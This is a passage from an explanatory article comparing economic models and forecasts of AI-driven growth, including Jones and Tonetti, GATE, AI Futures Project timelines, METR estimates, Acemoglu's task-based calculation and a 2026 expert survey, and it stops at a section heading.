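In this model, a middle rate can last as long as automation continues at the same pace. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and Jones points out that continuing at the old pace would not raise growth. AI might only be the latest invention that keeps growth at 2%. To add 5 percentage points to growth, it would have to triple the pace of automation. The formula is exact only when machines do nearly everything, and Jones says it is unclear whether it applies to a modern economy.

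Jones and Tonetti go further with a model in which automation and research drive each other. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In one version, machines improve at the rate seen across American business, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. In the other, they improve at the rate seen in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

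Growth in the faster version passes through the whole middle range. Slides from May 2026 for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* raise simulated growth in 2040 from about 10% to 13%. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already above 4%, more than double the actual trend, so its dates are best read as years counted from when machines everywhere start improving like computers. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

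In the slower version, the growth rate gradually rises toward 19% a year, which would be enormous but stable. Jones and Tonetti derive this rate from Φ (phi), the overall strength of the feedback between ideas, machines and output. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person settles at nΦ/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, that gives 19%. A Φ of 0.8 would give 4%, and 0.9 would give 9%. If Φ is 1 or above, growth explodes.

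Small errors in the data could move the forecast from one of these outcomes to another. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for Φ based on today's growth and automation rates. It implies long-run growth of about 7% if machines take over 1.5% of the remaining tasks a year, and an explosion if they take over 1.8%. No one can measure automation that precisely. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in past decades, a method they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting automation rate, the speed advantage of machines over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

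Their predictions for the next few decades are less fragile because growth takes so long to approach its final rate. In the slower version, whether people end up doing 3% of tasks or none hardly matters before 2100. By then it would matter a lot, because growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task and falls to about 0.5% if they can't.

### Feedback between industries

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* starts from the fact that progress in one industry helps research in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software companies run more AI researchers. The paper treats these links as an *innovation network* and adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research in every industry.

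In a single industry, progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in technology speeds up further improvement by more than 1%. With several industries, economists put these effects in a matrix and calculate its *dominant eigenvalue*, which measures their combined strength. Growth is explosive if that number is above 1.

Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in its own industry by 0.6% and in the other by 0.5%. Neither industry could keep accelerating on its own, but if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for an explosion. Each industry has to speed up the other. If a 1% improvement in chips sped up software progress by only 0.2%, the combined strength would fall from 1.1 to about 0.92, below the threshold of 1, and growth would fade.

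Automation strengthens these links. A human research staff grows slowly however good the technology gets, while an AI research staff grows with the efficiency of its software, the quality of its chips and the money available to buy more of them. Weak feedback in each industry can therefore add up to explosive growth. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other industries. The simulation reaches a *singularity*, the point at which economic output becomes infinite, in less than six years.

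Jones and Tonetti's model contains the same kind of feedback as the six-year simulation, but income in it takes about 40 years to become infinite, even when every machine improves as fast as computers do. The six-year simulation starts with AI already doing all software research, while in Jones and Tonetti's model machines take over tasks gradually, as the machines become cheaper than people. Tasks in their model are also much harder to substitute for one another. When Davidson and colleagues add bottlenecks to their own model, their result holds only if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The gap between six years and 40 therefore comes largely from different assumptions about how soon AI will do all of some kinds of work, and how much the remaining work will slow growth.

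The economic loop may be slower than the technological one. AI companies already spend their revenue on chips, but the wider economy feeds back into AI only after other firms adopt it, earn more and invest the proceeds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists five further quantities that economists would need to estimate before they could include this loop. There is little direct evidence for one of them, how much GDP rises when AI becomes more capable. Larger simulations, such as GATE and the Full Takeoff Model, must rely on assumed values for many of the same links.

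### Limits on how many researchers can work at once

The research equation assumes that more researchers always help. If λ is 1, going from one billion AI researchers to two billion doubles the pace of progress, just as going from 100 to 200 does. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster. However many engineers there are, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They must find improvements, install them and test them, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

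AI research has similar limits. A training run consists partly of calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Coordination is a separate problem. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible *parallelization technology*, and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, useful research effort equals the number of researchers or the number this technology can keep productively busy, whichever is smaller.

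Three outcomes are then possible, and the research equation can illustrate them. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that automated research would explode if there were no limit on parallel work. Suppose also that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises in proportion to A^p.

- If p is 1 or more, the limit keeps up with the number of AI researchers, and growth explodes as before.
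- If p is 0.9, the limit falls behind, but growth still accelerates. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7% instead of 15%.
- If p is 0.8, growth stops accelerating and stays constant.

In the last case, automating research could raise the growth rate once and then leave it there, which would be another way to get a lasting middle rate. It would be a coincidence if p were exactly 0.8, but the growth rate would change only slowly if p were close to that. If p were 0.75, for example, each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by 3%.

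Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with identical knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. That could greatly increase how many can work together, though the number would remain finite. AI can also speed up research without more researchers, by getting smarter or thinking in more varied ways. At present, copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

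Researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit on how many agents can usefully work at once. Until someone does this, past growth in algorithmic efficiency can't settle whether automated research would explode, because that growth happened when companies were short of researchers rather than ways to use them.

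### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

Even perfectly coordinated researchers need compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If labor and experimental compute are hard to substitute for each other, a large influx of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

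Another estimate the paper cites puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Under the weak-links formula, if AI made that labor free while experimental compute stayed the same, research effort would rise by at most 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 and at most 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 1 or more, the increase would have no limit.

Economists don't know which of these cases is closest. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labor and compute. The new paper calls their findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that no one knows whether experiments must get bigger as frontier models do. If a useful experiment takes a fixed fraction of the compute in a frontier training run, the same chips can run fewer experiments each year, and extra labor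 can do little to make up for the loss. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, clever experiment design can replace a lot of compute.

An AI company could measure the elasticity directly by giving its teams random amounts of labor and compute, but this would be expensive. It could instead ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone barely helped but doubling both helped a lot, labor and compute would be poor substitutes for each other.

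### Measured and guessed parameters

The main quantities in these models rest on evidence of very different quality:

| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | Measured up to 2024; other estimates reach 10-fold |
| Growth of research effort | 3-fold a year | Partly measured; the split of spending between inputs is unknown |
| AI capability gained from better algorithms | 6.5 ECI points per 2.7-fold gain | Measured for compute, and assumed to be the same for algorithms |
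| Research effort gained per ECI point | About 9% | Rough guess from engineers' own reports |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | Chosen from the literature; probably below 1 |
| Past pace of automation | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year | ChatGPT's judgments |
| Yearly improvement of people at human tasks | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Share of tasks that machines can never do | 0% or 3% | Chosen to illustrate different outcomes |
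| Elasticity between research labor and experimental compute | None agreed | One inconclusive attempt |
| Growth of parallelization technology | None | Not measured |

Economists know most about how AI models respond to compute and algorithms. They know least about how much research AI can do and how much the remaining human work will slow research down, and these last two quantities determine whether a middle rate lasts or gives way to an explosion.

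Some of the measured values may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, each unit of effort now yields less than it did in the older data. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor, but there are no public figures for AI labor.

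## What simulation models predict

A simulation assigns a number to each quantity in a growth model and calculates what happens year by year. Most takeoff simulations start from compute: modelers estimate how much effective compute AI needs to do a given share of human work, and how quickly developers will accumulate it. Dividing the amount by the rate gives a rough takeoff length, but people disagree about both estimates.

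### Davidson's gap

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his 2023 report, the length of takeoff depends mainly on how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much.

Developers cross that gap in four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and in ten years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The current pace is close to tenfold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts progress at 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a 2.7-fold increase in compute raises the score by 6.5 points, as in the last section, then a 15-point rise corresponds to about a tenfold increase.

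In Davidson's simulation, AI progress speeds up during takeoff because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work attracts more investment and takes over some of the research. He estimated about a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than one year, a 50% chance that it would last less than three, and an 80% chance that it would last less than ten.

The width of the gap was an educated guess. When Epoch AI adopted the idea for its own model two years later, it still called its evidence for the width weak.

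### One cycle of GATE

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) extends the calculation to world GDP. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), starts the world economy in 2025 with an output of about $110 trillion. An imaginary "social planner", who knows how the technology will develop, divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner tries to maximize the value of consumption over the long run.

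Money spent on chips adds to the stock of compute, Q:

dQ/dt = new compute − 0.3 × Q

The second term means that 30% of the stock breaks down or becomes obsolete each year. New compute also gets more expensive when the planner is in a hurry, since a chip factory takes around two years to build. If new chips add a fraction g to the stock in a year, the planner pays this multiple of their normal price:

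((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / 8g

Adding 10% to the stock costs about a third more than normal, adding 50% costs almost four times the normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times. These *adjustment costs* slow the cycle more than anything else, and they look too high. The world's stock of AI chips has roughly tripled each year. By this formula, buyers should have paid at least 39 times the normal price for that growth, but they have paid far less.

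Effective compute is Q multiplied by S, the efficiency of the software. S grows according to the same kind of research equation as in the last section, with dollars in place of researchers. Returns diminish sharply, so doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. A better algorithm raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, while a better chip design helps only the chips that firms buy afterwards.

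The planner uses some effective compute to train larger models, and larger models can do more. The automated share of tasks, f, starts at 10% and stays there until training compute, C, passes a lower threshold. It then rises in proportion to the logarithm of C:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(C / C_low) / log(C_full / C_low)

With the default settings, C_full, the compute needed to automate everything, is 10^36.5 operations, and the lower threshold, C_low, is about 10^30.6. Each tenfold increase in compute between the two automates another 15% of all tasks. The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10^25 operations, about five powers of ten short of C_low. Running a model for longer on each task can make up as much as half of that shortfall. C_full is based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and Epoch AI lets users set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

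The rest of the effective compute runs "digital workers". The number working on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute each worker needs, which ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. Even when AI can do a task, there may be too little compute for it to do much of the work. All the compute available for running AI at the start, about 10^28 operations a year, could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

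Finally, people, digital workers and capital produce output:

Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65

K is capital and L combines the work done on every task. If x is the amount of work done on one task, L is the average of x^(−0.65) over all tasks, raised to the power −1/0.65. This is the weak-links formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61. Suppose AI went from doing no work to supplying unlimited work on half of all tasks, while capital stayed fixed. Output would double if the displaced workers left the labor force, and would rise about 3.1-fold if they all moved to the remaining tasks. By default, they all move at no cost.

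The planner then reinvests part of the larger output, and the cycle starts again. A, which stands for all other technology, never changes. AI in GATE therefore doesn't invent better batteries or drugs, and growth comes entirely from accumulating machines and digital workers. Epoch AI thinks this omission makes the growth figures too low. Models that rely on accumulation alone also usually predict that growth after full automation levels off at a high rate instead of accelerating forever.

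### How long GATE's growth stays in the middle

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the GATE model, reports that while AI is taking over tasks, the model produces growth of 2 to 20 times the recent world average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%. The change takes about a decade, and growth accelerates most sharply near the end. The world economy passes through every rung of the ladder above the lowest ones without settling at any of them.

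Three optional settings make the takeoff more gradual. In the first, investors are unsure whether automation will stall before it is complete, so they commit less money early. In the second, they undervalue research, by a factor of eight by default, because competitors share the benefits. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three turned on, Potlogea and Ho still got world growth of 12% by the time AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Growth became explosive around full automation.

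Twelve percent is well inside the intermediate range, but the economy might not stay there long. On the default curve, going from 40% of tasks to all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes four years.

Users can stretch this period by changing other assumptions:

- A wider gap. Epoch AI's range for the distance between C_low and C_full runs from about 4.3 to 8.6 powers of ten, with 5.9 as the default. If C_full stays where it is, a wider gap means that automation starts earlier, which spreads the same gain over more years. At a tenfold increase a year, the widest gap takes almost nine years to cross and the default takes six.
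- Stronger bottlenecks. At the lowest elasticity in Epoch AI's range, about 0.17, unlimited AI work on half of all tasks raises output by only 9% if displaced workers leave, instead of doubling it.
- Scarce land and natural resources. By default they don't limit output at all, and doubling both capital and combined labor doubles output. If natural resources have the largest weight that Epoch AI allows, the same doubling raises output by 62%.

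Of the three items on this list, only scarce resources would still restrain growth after AI could do every task. The other two just delay the acceleration, because Epoch AI built GATE on the premise that enough compute will eventually automate every task. GATE therefore can't represent the view that humans will always do some essential work. Its users can represent policy, though, for example by capping the size of training runs or taxing chips.

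### Forecasts that stop at capability

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI capabilities rather than GDP. Its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, came with a takeoff forecast in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. "Superintelligence" here means AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Davidson's three-year takeoff covers a different range of capabilities, starting with much weaker systems.

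AI Futures Project has revised its dates repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because in the new model AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

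The August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explains the group's preferred method with a model simple enough to work out by hand. The model defines *uplift* as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and full automation of coding at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

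The predicted wait depends heavily on the initial uplift, which nobody has measured well. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would lengthen it to almost four years, but that figure comes from an experiment whose designers thought it understated the effect.

The same revision made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The group had overlooked that a company must train a new model before a better algorithm can improve its AI researchers. Including this delay, which is Ord's point about generation time, lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs.

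The forecast then sped up again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal evidence and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this estimate to a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

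They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly AI good enough that a company would rather have only the AI than only the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median arrival date moved earlier, to February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because a high level reached by slow growth implies less growth to come.

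Most of the new confidence rests on METR's estimate, which outsiders can't check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and at 1.3 most of the surprise in the estimate would disappear.

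A much simpler simulation gives a later date but still predicts large effects from AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It extrapolates the growth trends in compute and algorithms as of February 2026, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its runs, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

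### Whether the feedback would sustain itself

These forecasts all assume that companies keep adding chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. He finds that it would do so only if two ratios both exceeded 1.

The efficiency ratio compares how fast AI becomes more efficient with how fast research effort grows. Tadepalli estimates that each year the compute needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold, while staff at the leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

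The capability ratio concerns how quickly AI takes over the research tasks that still need people. No one has a list of those tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. With GATE's elasticity of 0.61, the ratio comes to 3.45.

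The 60% figure is the least certain part of the calculation. METR's test tasks are not a sample of AI researchers' daily work, and a laboratory with many months-long projects would have much more work left after each doubling. Tadepalli allows for a wide range, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability ratio.

He drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. In 49% of draws, both ratios exceeded 1, though he cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

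His equations can also be used to estimate how fast an explosion would be. In the long run, with a ratio of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate of AI technology by about 5%. Progress would accelerate, but for years it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. At 2.21, the top of his 95% interval for the lower of the two ratios, each doubling of research would more than double the growth rate. The published evidence is compatible with both outcomes and with no sustained acceleration.

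Tadepalli leaves out companies' need for compute to run experiments and training, which could stop an explosion even if both ratios were high. His data also mostly predate the speedup that METR reported, but that speedup doesn't settle his question because Anthropic achieved it while its supply of chips was growing.

### How the models compare

| Model | Main inputs | Output | Assumption that drives the speed |
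|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Investment, compute, algorithms | Capability, with GDP as a further result | How much effective compute separates 20% of cognitive tasks from 100% |
| *GATE* | Investment, chips, algorithms, labor, capital | World GDP and the share of tasks automated | Enough compute automates every task |
| AI Futures Model | Compute, coding uplift, AI's skill at choosing experiments | Dates of capability milestones | How quickly AI's contribution to research grows |
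| METR's simpler model | Growth of compute and algorithms | Share of AI research automated | Trends from early 2026 continue |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Growth of efficiency, staff and time horizons | Whether AI progress accelerates with fixed compute | Efficiency grows faster than research effort |

Only the first two models produce a growth rate for the economy. To forecast GDP from the others, one also has to estimate how quickly firms will adopt what the laboratories build. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could be followed by explosive growth in 2029 or by a decade of 5% growth.

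### Checking the models against events

GATE's default settings produce far too much AI investment. When Epoch AI ran them, the model's planner immediately spent 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch AI put at nearly $20 trillion a year. Another figure for the model's optimal investment in 2025 is about $25 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment that year, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. The model's figures are around 50 or 60 times that amount, though the comparison is rough because other companies and governments also bought chips and some of the $410 billion went on other things.

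The planner's budget is a recommendation, though, and companies were unlikely to follow it. They don't know that AI will eventually automate everything, they capture only part of the benefit of their research, and they have to persuade lenders. Even a real investor who shared the planner's beliefs could not have raised $20 trillion. So the gap between this budget and actual investment doesn't show that large investments in AI would have been wasted, or that automation will raise growth less than GATE predicts.

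GATE's default path can't be used as a timetable, because investment below that path means that automation comes later. The delay may be smaller than the gap in spending suggests, because rushed expansion is very expensive in GATE. With the default settings, spending $20 trillion on chips in the first year buys only about three times as much compute as $410 billion.

The miss is also evidence against the default assumptions taken together, because a planner who expected a smaller or more distant payoff would spend less. Epoch AI calls the result unrealistic and blames the assumption that AI software can replace people at every task, when many jobs would also need robots. If that is right, the model's growth rates are too high, as is its investment. If investors are instead being cautious, the growth rates could be right and the dates wrong. The spending figures are consistent with both explanations.

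Today's GDP can't test GATE either, because in the model investment comes well before the output it pays for, and growth stays fairly ordinary until training compute reaches the lower threshold. A better test will come once compute reaches that threshold, because each further tenfold increase should then automate about 15% of all tasks. If compute grew another 100- to 1,000-fold and AI took over only a few percent of tasks, GATE's picture of automation would be wrong, however much investors had spent.

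The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to grade because it made many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and averaging method. It also listed as a clear miss the prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

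The scenario may have been too slow on the measure that matters most for takeoff. If METR's estimate is right, AI was speeding up AI research in November 2026 by as much as it did five months later in the scenario. The forecasters had not expected this. In August, Eli Lifland wrote that 2030 looked like a better median for a superhuman coder than the December 2028 of the group's original model. By November, he and his colleagues expected AI that could replace AI researchers as well as coders, probably within about a year.

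## Estimates from tasks and from expert surveys

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on growth without modeling chips or feedback. They can add up what AI will save on each kind of work, or ask well-informed people what growth rate they expect. Both approaches usually give much lower figures than the simulations.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

A task-based estimate multiplies three numbers: the share of the economy's work that AI could affect, the share of that work firms would find worth handing to AI, and the saving on each task. The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. If an activity accounts for a tenth of all spending and its cost falls by 20%, economy-wide productivity rises by about 2%.

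Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation is the usual starting point. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists its inputs. AI could affect 20% of US tasks, firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and AI would save 27% of the labor cost. The first two numbers give 4.6% of all tasks. Labor is only part of what a task costs, and Acemoglu's published total implies that he put that part at about 57%:

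0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

The result is a gain of 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. He forecasts a larger gain in GDP, about 0.12 percentage points a year, because more productive firms also invest more. He also gives a lower TFP estimate of 0.53%, because early studies measured AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and some later gains will have to come from tasks that depend heavily on context.

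### Other estimates on the same scale

The table compares Acemoglu's result with other forecasts, most of them also built from tasks. Cunningham's collection includes figures from the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the IMF, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5% over a decade. Anthropic estimated that the AI models then available could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, according to TIME. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so faster productivity growth raises GDP growth by the same amount if people work the same hours.

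| Forecast | Published figure | Additional growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024), US | TFP 0.71% higher after ten years | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton (2025), US | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 |
| IMF (2025), Europe | Productivity 1% higher after five years | 0.2 |
| Oxford Economics, US | Productivity 3.5% higher after ten years | 0.3 |
| OECD (2025), US and UK | Labor productivity growth up 0.4 to 1.3 points | 0.4 to 1.3 |
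| Goldman Sachs (2023), US | Labor productivity growth up just under 1.5 points | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, US | Labor productivity growth up 1.8 points | 1.8 |
| Baily and colleagues (2023), US | Productivity 18% higher after ten years, plus 1 point a year from innovation | 2.7 |

The low and high forecasts assume similar savings per task but differ in how much of the economy gets them. Acemoglu used a saving of 27%, the OECD and Baily's group 30%, and Penn Wharton 25% rising to 40%. Acemoglu applied the saving to 4.6% of tasks, while Baily and colleagues applied it to all cognitive work, which they put at 60% of the economy. If 60% replaces 4.6% in Acemoglu's formula, TFP rises by 9.3% over ten years, or 0.9 points a year, not counting the effect of any extra investment.

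Raising only one of Acemoglu's inputs isn't enough to add more than 1 point a year. The ten-year gain would be 3.6% if AI could affect every task but firms still automated only 23% of them, 3.1% if firms automated every task that AI could affect, and 2.6% if AI made the labor in his 4.6% of tasks free. Each of these changes adds less than 0.4 points a year. To add more than 1, AI has to be useful across much of the economy, and firms have to adopt it for most of that work within a decade.

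Penn Wharton and the IMF took their 23% from the same 2024 study that Acemoglu used, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Cheaper or better AI would raise all three estimates.

The forecasts' ten-year periods also begin at different times. Acemoglu's began in 2024. Goldman Sachs's begins once businesses have widely adopted AI. With earlier technologies, that took about 20 years from the breakthrough. For its figure, Anthropic assumes that AI spreads fully within a decade. If the same total gain took two decades, it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year instead of 1.8.

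### What the multiplication leaves out

Like the weak-links formula, the multiplication gives a one-time gain, and nothing in it makes next year's gain bigger than this year's. Even if every input were 100%, productivity would only double, and Hulten's theorem doesn't hold for changes that large.

A fixed list of tasks also leaves out new ones. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of nurses monitoring patients remotely, a task nobody did 30 years ago. Penn Wharton's forecast excludes new tasks, new products and improvements in quality.

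Faster research is also missing, unless the economist adds it as an assumption. Baily and colleagues did this by assuming that AI permanently raises annual productivity growth by 1 percentage point. On their figures, productivity nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI. The extra point stays constant, so the growth rate rises once and then holds steady.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put new tasks and faster research into a task-based model of the US economy up to 2030. They describe three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them:

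- Modest. AI does 4% of tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI.
- Substantial. AI could do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most of that work without it. GDP is 8.3% higher, and the economy grows at about twice its normal rate.
- Extreme. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP is 32% higher, and growth reaches 15% a year.

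These gains add about 0.4, 2 and 7 percentage points to annual growth, averaged over four years. A task-based model can therefore produce double-digit growth if AI takes over work quickly enough. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so their total pay barely changes even though the economy is a third larger.

The model still can't produce runaway growth. AI speeds up research, but physical tasks limit the speedup, and the extra ideas raise labor productivity by well under 1% in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a lower bound because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also left out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

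The data can't yet show which scenario is closest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity still appears small, but the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028.

### What the experts expected

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts work at AI companies or on AI policy, and superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The survey took about eight hours. Of the 4,866 economists and AI experts invited, 147 finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion.

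Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress. AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems.
- Moderate progress. AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid but incremental advances, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
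- Rapid progress. No freelance programmer can outperform AI. AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots do household and factory work better than most people.

An ability counted only if AI could do it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it.

| Group | Chance of moderate progress | Chance of rapid progress | Growth forecast, 2025–2029 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2045–2049 (80% interval) |
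|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 47% | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 46% | 16% | 2.5% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 42% | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| Public | 41% | 18% | 2.4% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) |

The growth figures are medians. The respondents were slightly more optimistic than official and private forecasters, who mostly expected about 2% a year for the same period. Economists expected growth of 2.0% in the late 2040s if AI progress was slow and 3.5% if it was rapid. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is near the bottom of the intermediate range. For AI experts, the difference was 2.7 points.

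In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They expected aging populations and trade wars to offset some of AI's benefits, and they expected shortages of power, chips and data centers to slow its spread. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has before.

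Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s. Even if AI progress is slow until 2030, AI still has almost two decades to reach the level described in the rapid scenario. An economist who thought such AI would transform growth should expect fast growth by 2050 in most scenarios, unless progress stalled. But the median economist expected 2.5% growth overall, which suggests that most of them doubt either that AI will reach that level by then or that it would matter much for growth.

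### Why the economists disagreed

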